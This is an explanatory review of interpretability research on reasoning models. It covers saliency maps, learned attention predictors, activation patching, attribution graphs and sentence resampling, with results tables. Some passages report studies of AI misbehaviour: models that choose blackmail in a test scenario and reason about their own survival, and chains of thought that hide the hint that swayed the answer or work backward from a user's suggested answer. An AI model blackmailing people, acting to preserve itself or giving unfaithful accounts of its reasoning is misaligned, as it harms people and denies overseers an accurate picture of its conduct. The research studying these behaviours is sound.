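Hiding every region for every step takes too long for a person watching the model reason, so Kang and colleagues trained a predictor. It averages each head's attention from the step to the region, multiplies that average by a learned weight for the head, and adds up the results across all heads and layers. They fitted the weights on 2,000 examples, each with 32 random combinations of hidden regions, in about four and a half hours on one GPU. The predictor can run while the model writes because the model already computes the attention weights.

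They tested it on four models and five kinds of task. The averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking were:

| Method | Rank correlation with the measured effects | Drop in log-probability after hiding the top five regions | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradients at the pixels | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
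| Learned predictor | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores should have an average rank correlation near zero, so something in the measure seems to raise the values. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the values themselves. Average attention did only slightly better than random scores. With a suitable weight for each head, the same attention data matched AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, using about a hundredth of the computation. Attention does contain information about influence, but the researchers had to hide regions to learn which heads mattered.

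The learned weights also depend on the task. A predictor trained on mathematics had a correlation of 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.70 for one trained on documents. Because the test keeps the written text fixed, it does not measure how the image affected which words the model generated.

### Stable and wandering maps

Kang and colleagues used the estimates for each step to follow how the influential regions changed during reasoning. They treated each step's estimated effects as a point in space and traced the path through these points. In 1,500 successful and 1,500 unsuccessful chains of thought, the average path length was 0.003 when the answer was right and 0.006 when it was wrong. Paths for wrong answers also had more detours. After 30% of the reasoning, the amount of detour predicted failure with an AUC of 0.69 (0.5 is guessing), which would be a useful warning even if the cause were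 unknown.

The researchers interpret the difference as "reduced hypothesis switching", meaning that successful chains settle early on a consistent set of regions, while failing ones keep changing the regions they rely on. Some of that change may instead be error in the predictor's estimates. The researchers fitted the predictor only on samples that the model had answered correctly, and they found that its accuracy falls in incorrect chains after about 20% of the reasoning. Hiding the regions directly in a sample of failed chains would separate the two explanations, since it does not depend on the predictor.

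### From the image through the text to the answer

*Saliency-R1* describes a faster map that needs neither a trained predictor nor a backward pass. The method calculates what each visual token adds directly to a written token's logit, as in the example with the carriages, sums this over all heads and layers, and sets negative totals to zero. It leaves out indirect contributions, such as information that passes from the image to an earlier word and from there to the current one. The researchers accept that other methods may be more faithful, but they wanted one that needed little enough compute to use during training.

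For the final answer, the method accounts for one indirect route from the image, through the words of the chain of thought, by multiplying attention weights. Suppose the attention weight from "five" to the written word "three" is 0.5, and the weight from "three" to the last carriages is 0.4. The route through "three" then has a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The method adds up the routes through all the words of the chain of thought to get each visual token's weight for the answer, and uses it in place of the ordinary attention weight in the calculation.

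This calculation only roughly follows how information moves through the model, because it multiplies attention weights from the same layer and head. If "three" picks up information about the carriages in one layer, that information can reach "five" only in a later layer. The paper calls the procedure "heuristic", and a bright region on the resulting map only hints at a possible route. The calculation also leaves out the image's effect on the choice of words.

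The researchers tested their maps on Qwen2.5-VL-3B by deleting or restoring the highest-ranked pixels. They scaled the log-probability of the model's response so that a blank image scored 0 and the intact image 100. On 1,000 photographs from a captioning dataset, the scores were:

| Method | After deleting the top 30% (lower is better) | After restoring the top 30% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
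| Grad-CAM | 78.3 | 28.0 |
| Raw attention | 73.5 | 16.0 |
| AttnLRP | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| Saliency-R1 | 50.3 | 45.2 |

Grad-CAM did poorly, perhaps partly because averaging discards information about where the model attended. Its scores were identical to CAM's, which suggests that both took their channel weights from the linear layer that produces the logits. The new method did about as well as AttnLRP. Since captions need no chain of thought, this result supports the method's estimates of direct contributions but provides little evidence about contributions that pass through the reasoning text.

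### Influence between written steps

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, applied the product of attention and gradient to text alone. Their method, Step-Saliency, estimates how much each step of a chain of thought depends on the steps before it. For every written token t and earlier token k, it calculates

I(t, k) = (1/H) Σₕ | Aₕ(t, k) · ∂ℓ/∂Aₕ(t, k) |

where Aₕ(t, k) is the attention weight in head h, H is the number of heads, and ℓ is the negative log-probability of the written token. The method scales each token's values so that they add up to one, then averages them over all pairs of tokens in two steps. The result is a small table for each layer with one number for each pair of steps, and the question and the final summary count as steps as well. Because of the absolute values, a step that made a word less likely counts as much as one that supported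 it.

The researchers compared right and wrong answers to the same problems from models including GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and found two patterns in the wrong ones. In the first, which they call Shallow Lock-in, the values in early layers were concentrated on the current step and its neighbours, with little on the question. In the second, which they call Deep Decay, influence from the chain of thought faded faster in late layers than it did in right answers, and the summary depended mostly on itself and the last few steps.

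These patterns might cause the errors, or both might result from the model being stuck on a hard problem. A stuck model may repeat itself, in which case it will depend heavily on what it has just written. The averaging could also contribute to the patterns. If an earlier step of 20 tokens receives 40% of a token's influence, its average is 0.4/20 = 0.02. If the same 40% is spread over 40 earlier tokens, the average is 0.01. Earlier steps can therefore look weaker in a long chain of thought, and wrong answers may simply follow longer chains.

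### StepFlow

To test whether the patterns matter, Xu and colleagues built StepFlow, which changes the model's internal activations while the model writes. In the early layers, it enforces a minimum share of attention for earlier context, such as the question. Suppose the minimum is 20%, and a token gives 5% of its attention to the question, 85% to the current step and 10% to everything else. StepFlow multiplies the weights on the question by 4 and those on the current step by 70/85, so the shares become 20%, 70% and 10%. In the late layers, it averages the vectors that attention reads from the previous step and adds a small multiple of this average to the first token of the next step.

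The accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, was:

| Model | Unmodified | Best of five other methods | StepFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 39.2% | 43.3% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 50.2% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 54.9% | 59.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (medium effort) | 62.0% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
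| QwQ-32B-Preview | 40.0% | 44.0% | 48.0% |

StepFlow raised the 32B model's accuracy on two years of AIME problems from 63.8% to 70.6%, using about 1.35 times the computation of the unmodified model. Using the same amount of computation to generate longer answers instead raised accuracy to only 65.0%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the early-layer change alone raised the AIME25 score by 2.5 points and the late-layer change alone raised it by 2.0, but the two together raised it by 7.2.

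The gains are good evidence that strengthening these models' connection to earlier text improves their performance, but weaker evidence that Step-Saliency found the cause of the errors. StepFlow adjusts raw attention while the model writes and does not use the saliency values at that stage, so it might help even if the saliency maps were wrong.

Xu and colleagues argue that the benefit is specific to the layers they diagnosed. The 32B model was most accurate when they changed the first and last quarters of its layers (66.7%), and less accurate when they changed the first and last thirds (64.0%) or all the layers (62.3%). But all three versions change the outermost layers, and none changes only the middle ones, which would be a better test of the claim.

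They also classified the errors that StepFlow corrected. In 72% of cases, the model had dropped a premise or failed to carry an intermediate result forward, while conceptual errors made up 10–14%. This supports their account only if the two kinds of error were similarly common before StepFlow was applied. They call the causal link between the saliency patterns and the gains "suggestive rather than formally proved".

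### Seven maps for one diagnosis

*Step-CoT* does not test its seven narrowing maps with an intervention of this kind. Its model answers seven fixed questions about a chest X-ray. It first decides whether anything is abnormal, then describes the abnormality's distribution, pattern, location, shape and effects on nearby structures, and finally gives a diagnosis.

The order of the questions, which the designers chose, could produce the narrowing by itself. Deciding whether anything is abnormal requires looking at both lungs, whereas describing the edge of a lesion requires looking at the lesion.

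The model's design makes it plausible that the maps differ because each classifier uses different parts of the same image vector. According to the paper, an image encoder turns the X-ray into a vector, and the classifier for each question combines this vector with the text of the questions and a memory of earlier predictions. The paper describes no step that feeds earlier findings back to the encoder to change which parts of the X-ray it emphasizes.

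The narrowing also has no clear meaning for most of the dataset, because about 67% of the 10,068 X-rays are diagnosed as "normal" and the questions about the lesion don't apply to them.

The paper does include a test of whether the steps depend on one another. Removing the memory lowered accuracy on the diagnosis from 78.3% to 65.5%, which the researchers take as proof that the model needs to carry findings from step to step. But accuracy on the first question, when the model has no earlier findings to remember, fell even further, from 91.8% to 73.7%. Removing the memory evidently damaged the network in some more general way.

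### Attention to the image during long reasoning

Researchers have also concluded from measurements taken during reasoning that models use the image less as they go on. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) stopped three vision-language models at various points in their chains of thought and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, MMStar and HallusionBench, it ended more than 2% below its peak.

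The researchers had GPT-5 sort the errors of one of these models, Vision-R1. GPT-5 classified 55% as errors of perception, such as misreading a chart, and 33% as errors of logic. Most of the perception errors were "recoverable", meaning the model gave the right answer at some earlier stopping point. They acknowledge that this is a loose measure. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guessed independently at four stopping points would be right at least once 94% of the time.

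To explain the decline, they plotted the share of attention that Vision-R1 gave to the image while it solved one randomly chosen problem. The share fell as the text grew and became negligible towards the end. They call this "visual forgetting".

The image's share of attention falls partly because the text grows longer. If an image has 1,000 tokens, the question has 100, and the model always attends equally to every token, the image receives 91% of the attention when the model begins to write and 50% after another 900 tokens of text. This dilution probably doesn't fully explain a drop to almost nothing. Even then, the model may no longer need the image if its earlier text and activations already contain the relevant information.

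The better evidence comes from two interventions. Tian and colleagues inserted the image again at four points during the reasoning, which raised accuracy by around 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. They also tried inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image", which helped less. Repeating the image automatically increases its share of attention because it adds visual tokens. The sentence adds none, yet attention to the image still jumped, so the model can direct more attention to the picture when the text prompts it to. A gain of this size is evidence that forgetting the image is one cause that holds reasoning back in these tasks, though the researchers conclude that it is the "fundamental cause".

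Some newer models reason partly without words. At certain positions, they pass a hidden state, called a latent token, directly to the next step instead of converting it into a written token. Latent tokens have no text to compare with a heatmap, so researchers have to study them through their effects. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that latent tokens responded only weakly to image changes that changed the correct answer. The paper suggests that the usual training may be responsible, because it rewards the final answer without directly guiding what the latent tokens should preserve.

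Their remedy, ReaLVR, trains latent tokens to resemble the relevant part of the image more than parts of other images. It applies more of this training to the tokens that receive more attention from the correct answer than from the model's wrong answers. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ReaLVR averaged 63.7% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 60.4% for the standard method.

Xiao and colleagues also replaced the eight latent tokens that received the most attention from the answer and kept everything else fixed. The probability of the correct answer fell by 4 percentage points in the standard model and 11 in their model, ReaLVR. The small drop in the standard model is another case of tokens receiving high attention but having little influence, although the remaining tokens may have held the same information. They also report that ReaLVR's latent tokens match the relevant regions better, but this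 is less informative than the replacement test because the training rewarded almost the same thing.

### Rewarding a model for its maps

*Saliency-R1* goes further and uses the heatmap itself as a reward. People had drawn a box around the part of each image needed to answer a question. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring ones more likely in future. The score consisted of points for a correct answer, the right format and

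alignment = (heat inside the box) / (heat in the whole image)

On held-out test images, the average share of heat inside the box rose from 19.3% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 30.1% after training with the heatmap reward. The researchers present this as better interpretability, but the training rewarded that same quantity. A version trained the same way without the heatmap reward reached 25.3%. That smaller rise is a more convincing sign that better answers go with greater use of the relevant region, because that version's training did not directly reward heat inside the box.

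A model could earn the reward by relying more on the boxed region. It could also earn it by increasing the region's direct contributions to the logits while still using other regions through indirect routes, which the map mostly leaves out. Heo and colleagues, who set out to produce false maps, showed that training can shift heatmaps with little effect on predictions. There is no evidence that this reward had the same effect. But the deletion tests were run on an original model, and a map can become less faithful once a model is rewarded for how the map looks, so the tests would have to be repeated after training.

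The reward's effect on accuracy is also uncertain. In the original experiments, the average gain over training without it was 1.5%. Berger and colleagues repeated the training on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and tested it on 25 benchmarks. The average score was 63.6 with the heatmap reward and 63.5 for their own comparison model without it.

Berger and colleagues object to fixed boxes because a model may have several good ways to reach an answer. Their method, Self-Saliency, takes the target from the model's own text. It splits the chain of thought into steps and keeps those that describe the image, leaving out plans and deductions. A separate model draws boxes around the objects that each step mentions. The reward is the average attention inside the boxes divided by the highest attention anywhere in the image. The attention comes from two heads in layer 22 of 36, chosen because their alignment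 with the text correlated most strongly with correct answers.

The trained model averaged 64.3 on the 25 benchmarks. Variants that rewarded attention to the centre of the image or to objects named in the question scored 63.4 and 63.3, slightly below the comparison model. This suggests that the match with the model's own text matters. However, dividing by the average attention instead of the highest gave only 63.2, so the gain also depends on this choice of divisor. The error bars cover the choice of test questions but not differences between training runs, which could matter for a gain of 0.8 points.

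A model can increase this reward by attending more to what it describes, or by describing what it already attends to. To find out which had happened, Berger and colleagues gave the models from before and after training the same 200 chains of thought and measured their attention. In the two rewarded heads, the share of attention inside the boxes was 0.462 both times. Averaged over all the heads in the layer, it rose from 0.612 to 0.621, a small but statistically significant change. The text changed much more, with average length falling from 230 to 150 tokens and the steps referring to larger regions. The researchers conclude that the model mainly adapted its text to its existing attention.

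The measurements fit that conclusion, but the earlier model had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Tian and colleagues cite work that found reinforcement learning tends to shorten the reasoning of vision-language models anyway. Some of the change in the text may therefore come from the rewards for correct answers. Comparing the text with text from the model trained without the attention reward would show whether it does.

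A model's text can adapt to its attention without becoming less faithful to its computation. If a model attends to a red car and learns to mention the car, its description may have become a better guide to that computation. But this holds only if those two attention heads affect the answer, which high attention alone doesn't establish.

The reward makes a match between text and map weaker evidence of what the model used. In an ordinary model, if the text mentions the car and the map marks it, the match is some evidence that the model used the car, because the model wasn't trained to produce matches. After Self-Saliency training, matches would be common even if the car had no effect on the answer. To check whether it did, a reader would need a measurement that the training did not reward, such as the change in the answer's probability when the car is hidden.

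## Tracing reasoning by changing its steps

If a model reaches its answer through an intermediate step, changing that step should change whatever depends on it. To test a claimed step, such as finding the cube before looking to its left, a researcher predicts what changing the step will do if the claim is right, then makes the change and compares the result with the prediction. The test is useful only if a rival claim would lead to a different prediction. Moving the cube distinguishes the two models that both answered "red" because it should change only one model's answer.

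The scheme works for an agent's moves, for activations within one forward pass and for written sentences:

| Sequence | Claimed step | Intervention | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in a video game | The agent watches for nearby enemies | Move an enemy closer | More heat on the enemy | Almost none |
| One forward pass | The model works out "Texas" before "Austin" | Replace Texas with California | The answer becomes "Sacramento" | It does |
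| Written reasoning | The model checks its text against the photograph | Plant a false statement about the photograph | The model corrects it | It does so in about half of cases |

### Stories about game-playing agents

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain agents that play Atari games. It found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 papers. Forty of them tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hardly testable, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

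Atrey and colleagues tested such explanations using versions of the games in which they could move objects or change the score. The game drew the altered frame itself, so the picture stayed consistent, unlike a blurred or painted-over frame. They made three kinds of heatmap, none of them Grad-CAM, for one agent per game.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and the heatmap was bright on the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim there. If so, the heat should follow the tunnel wherever it is. When the researchers shifted the bricks to the left, the heat on the tunnel weakened, and when they shifted them to the right, it grew stronger. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The heat therefore depended on the tunnel's location. The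 agent may still have aimed at tunnels, because the test didn't measure where it sent the ball.

In Amidar, the player has to walk along every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the heatmap as the player's figure. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might have used the score to tell how far along its usual route it was. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down from 3,000. Each change altered the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, so the display did affect its play. But the heat on the score stayed much the same, and changes in heat correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.041 to 0.274). The heatmap therefore didn't show how the agent used the score.

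Enemies in Amidar also seemed to grow brighter on the saliency map as they came closer. For one of the five enemies, 1,000 recorded frames showed a correlation of −0.275 between distance and brightness. When the researchers moved that enemy, the correlation weakened to −0.028. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it on their own.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five heatmap methods on four games. They also pointed out that the output for an action often combines how good the current situation is with how good that action is, so its heatmap mixes the two. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) uses a generative model to draw a complete altered game frame, meant to look realistic,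 which users can compare with the original. The paper reports tests of these explanations on people.

### Copying activations between runs

To change a step within a forward pass, researchers have to change activations. In activation patching, they overwrite activations in one run with those saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with the unfinished sentences "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre sentence and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence but replaces one layer's output with the saved version. If the model's next-word scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for other layers and word positions shows where the information is at each stage.

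The choice of sentences determines what the test can find. Copying activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would reveal where the model stores the language, but copying them from the Louvre sentence would not, because it is in English like the original Colosseum sentence.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying from a correct run into an altered one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a component C depends on A and B:

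| How C works | Copy the correct A into the altered run | Copy the altered A into the correct run |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both A and B | No effect | The answer breaks |
| Needs only one of them | The answer returns | No effect |

A researcher who copies in only one direction can therefore miss both A and B. Using both tests distinguishes AND from OR, which the products of gradients and activations failed to do in the earlier wheels and windows example.

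Researchers can use path patching to find the order of the steps. This method lets a copied activation affect only one later component, so it can show whether component A influences component C directly or only through component B. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases because the change spreads to every later layer.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin" without writing any intermediate step. It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised the answer. A saliency map over the words could mark "Dallas" and "capital" in either case.

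Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million features, many of which stand for recognisable concepts. They then calculated how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer, removed the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram in which points represent features and arrows represent their influences.

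In the graph for this question, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "Texas" and "capital" features together promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", which is a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left "Texas" largely intact. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features that they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

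A memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce "Sacramento", so the swap is strong evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to choose the capital. The swap doesn't measure how much of the original answer came from that representation and how much from the memorised link. *ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, and automates the grouping and description of features.

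Some results of such an experiment are not independent checks of the graph, because the researchers' technique fixes activations up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some early effects match it. They therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output. They also say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even in those examples, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

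The graphs also took the attention weights as given, so they could not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a July 2025 method that adds explanations of attention to the graphs, and a study of how replacement models can misrepresent a mechanism. Outside researchers can run tests on open-weight models with the software in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

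### Colours and shapes in CLIP

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) applied Grad-CAM to CLIP and then looked inside the network for a cause of what the heatmaps showed. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a text, and it supplies the image encoder for many vision-language models. In a picture of a green circle and a red square, the heatmap for "a green circle" marked the circle, but the heatmap for "a green square", which was not in the picture, was split between the two objects. The researchers took this as a failure to bind colours to shapes.

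That reading is plausible, but the same heatmap could come from a model that recognised two partial matches and correctly gave the phrase a low score. Grad-CAM's rescaling would make the map bright even with a low score.

The layer they describe using, the last one in the image encoder, is also a problem. CLIP takes its image vector from a separate summary token, so the patches' gradients should be zero at that layer, as they are at the last layer of a vision-language model. Any heat on the patches would then have to come from including the summary token in the average gradient, and it would not measure what each patch contributed.

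Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues suspected that CLIP mixes up the properties of different objects because some neurons respond to several properties, an overlap known as superposition. They made 500 pictures of simple coloured shapes, recorded the activations of 24,576 neurons, and counted which colours, shapes and positions occurred in the 30 pictures that activated each neuron most. One neuron responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. Pairs of properties that shared more neurons tended to lie closer together in CLIP's image vectors, and CLIP's vectors for them were more often closest to the average vector for the wrong property. The researchers call the correlation weak and leave a more direct causal test to future work.

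In such a test, researchers could silence the neuron that responds to both circles and squares, then count how often CLIP scores "a green square" higher than "a green circle" for pictures of a green circle. If the errors were just as frequent, the neuron's response to both shapes would probably not be their cause.

### Resampling written steps

Written reasoning is easier to change than activations, because a researcher can delete a sentence and let the model continue. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten difficult mathematics problems. They took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each problem, with an average of 144 sentences. For each sentence S, they generated 100 continuations with S in place and 100 from just before it, where the model could write something else. They kept the replacements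 that differed in meaning and compared the final answers:

importance(S) = KL( answers without S ‖ answers with S )

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero if they are the same. If the model always gives one of two answers, and is right 50% of the time without a sentence and 90% of the time with it, the sentence's importance is about 0.51.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each of the five digits takes up to four binary digits, so the model headed towards 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 (110 in binary) needs only three. Sentence 13, in which the model started converting the number to decimal, sharply raised its chance of answering correctly. An older test, which stops the model and makes it answer immediately, did not detect this because the model had not yet done the calculation. Across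 all the problems, sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered earlier steps had more influence than calculations, which often followed automatically from an earlier plan.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all later attention to a sentence and measured the effect on each sentence that followed. The results had an average correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling. The researchers consider this substantial, since blocking measures direct effects and resampling includes indirect ones. Still, the correlation is too low for either method to replace the other.

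A model may also write a deleted idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed away. They studied a test scenario in which models sometimes choose to blackmail someone, and some of the chains of thought included sentences about the model's own survival. These sentences usually stayed away after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences about how to carry out the blackmail had larger effects. Self-preservation was therefore not an important step in the written reasoning, although a tendency towards it could still have acted inside the network without being put into words.

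The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on its source. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other runs had little effect on the final decision, but sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. An experiment with handwritten edits can therefore underestimate how much a step matters.

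### False statements about a picture

In Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, ten vision-language models faced a false sentence at the start of their own reasoning. The sentence might give the wrong colour for an object that was plainly visible in the picture. The researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly both without help and after a true sentence, so that it was clearly able to solve them. The average shares of correct answers were:

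| Condition | Photographs | Charts | Mathematics shown as an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence, picture available | 94.3% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| False sentence, picture available | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| False sentence, evidence given as text | 86% | 79% | 87% |

The last row covers only questions that a model could solve from both the picture and the text. For photographs, the models were far better at correcting a false sentence when the evidence was in words.

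The models often attended to the right object even when they accepted the false statement. When MiMo-VL-7B accepted it, the object received 3.9 times as much attention per unit area as the rest of the picture, about the same as when the model answered correctly (3.8 times). For InternVL3.5-8B, the ratio was 1.5 when it accepted the statement and 3.1 when it answered correctly, so attention was more informative for that model. A per-step map can thus be bright on a black cap while the model answers "red" because its text says so. Two ways of increasing attention to the image changed the share of correct answers by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. Training InternVL3.5-8B on examples of checking a false sentence against the image raised its share of correct answers from 61.1% to 88.4%.

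These results show that written text can override the picture, but the models did not write the false sentence themselves. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) raises the concern that editing a medical vision-language model's reasoning may change its answer because the model defers to inserted text. Lyu and colleagues tested a related possibility by moving the false sentence into the user's question. Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy then rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma-4-26B's fell from 84% to 37%. Models evidently differ in whether they defer more to text in their own reasoning or to the user.

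Some models generate pictures as intermediate steps. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) removed these pictures or covered them with noise before the next step, and also removed or falsified the accompanying text. It concluded that the pictures mattered more than the text. But strong noise is an unusual input, so some of its effect may come from disrupting the model in general.

### Whether the text mentions what swayed the answer

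A chain of thought can leave out a cause of the answer. To test for this, researchers add a misleading cue, check whether it changes the answer, and look for it in the explanation. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, used visual marks and written hints that pointed to a wrong option. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 scenes with coloured polygons, all of which it had answered correctly without cues:

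| Misleading cues | Wrong answers that followed the cue | Of these, answers that mentioned no cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 | 40 |
| Marks and a written hint | 49 | 6 |

With both cues present, the explanations mentioned a cue more often, but the answers were worse. Of the 49 wrong answers, 35 had explanations that mentioned only the written hint, and eight had explanations that mentioned the marks. A reader would usually have blamed the hint alone, although the marks had been enough to mislead the model in 44 scenes. Asking the model to give evidence and acknowledge cues removed the last silent errors in a matched set of 40 scenes, but 39 of the answers were still wrong.

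To study how an unmentioned hint takes effect, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" and selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted the beginnings of these chains after the same questions without the hint. The more of the chain they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had affected many small choices of wording and argument. The written steps influenced the answer but did not show why the model had written them. A heatmap for the final answer also leaves out how the hint influenced it through these steps.

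Lindsey and colleagues traced one such case inside the network. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply cos(23423), which it could not calculate directly, by 5. The user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the attribution graph showed it had got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for these numbers and for the division, the model's value for the cosine moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the written calculation changed to match it. When the problem used the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, it always gave the correct final answer, whatever the user suggested.

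Planted hints make such tests clear but artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planted hints. It reports that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

### What can go wrong with an intervention

An intervention on a model's reasoning may produce the predicted answer even if the explanation behind the prediction is wrong. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common interventions put a network into states that do not occur in normal use. Such a state can produce the predicted answer by activating a hidden pathway that the model never otherwise uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that researchers have no list of interventions on real networks that succeed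 for the right reason, which makes it hard to test methods for detecting the problem.

This applies to the Dallas experiment, where the researchers suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their original values, probably outside their normal range. The California features came from an ordinary question about Oakland, which makes the swap more natural. But combining them with the rest of the Dallas run still created a state the model had not produced on its own.

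Backup components can make an important step look minor. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the rest of a network compensated for about 70% of the effect of a removed component. If the component normally adds 10 to the score for the right answer, removing it would lower the score by only 3. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that conclusions about the same model can also change with the metric and the way the input is corrupted.

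Interventions also take far more compute than the two passes of a Grad-CAM heatmap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a full search by activation patching needs a forward pass for every component. Resampling takes even more compute, since generating 100 continuations for each of 144 sentences produces 14,400 in total. If each is half as long as the average 4,208-token chain in Bogdan and colleagues' study, they add up to about 30 million tokens, each of which needs its own forward pass.

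### Heatmaps as a source of hypotheses

Gradients can help choose which interventions are worth that cost. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, estimates the effect of replacing an activation as

gradient × (new activation − old activation)

If the new activation is zero, this is HiResCAM's product of gradient and activation with the sign reversed. A researcher can therefore use a HiResCAM map before the ReLU to predict how far the score will fall when each cell is removed, then test the largest predictions by exact patching. This shortcut fails where the gradient is a poor estimate of a cell's effect. In the cube example, the gradient for the cube's position was almost zero, so testing only the brightest places would have missed the step that decided the answer.

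Heatmaps can also suggest which changes to the input to test. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly because it failed to avoid the ghosts. The agent's saliency maps suggested that it was not attending to them. A developer could test this by moving a ghost into the agent's path and checking whether the agent turns away. The review points out that such maps cover only the current state and do not show the agent's plan or goal.
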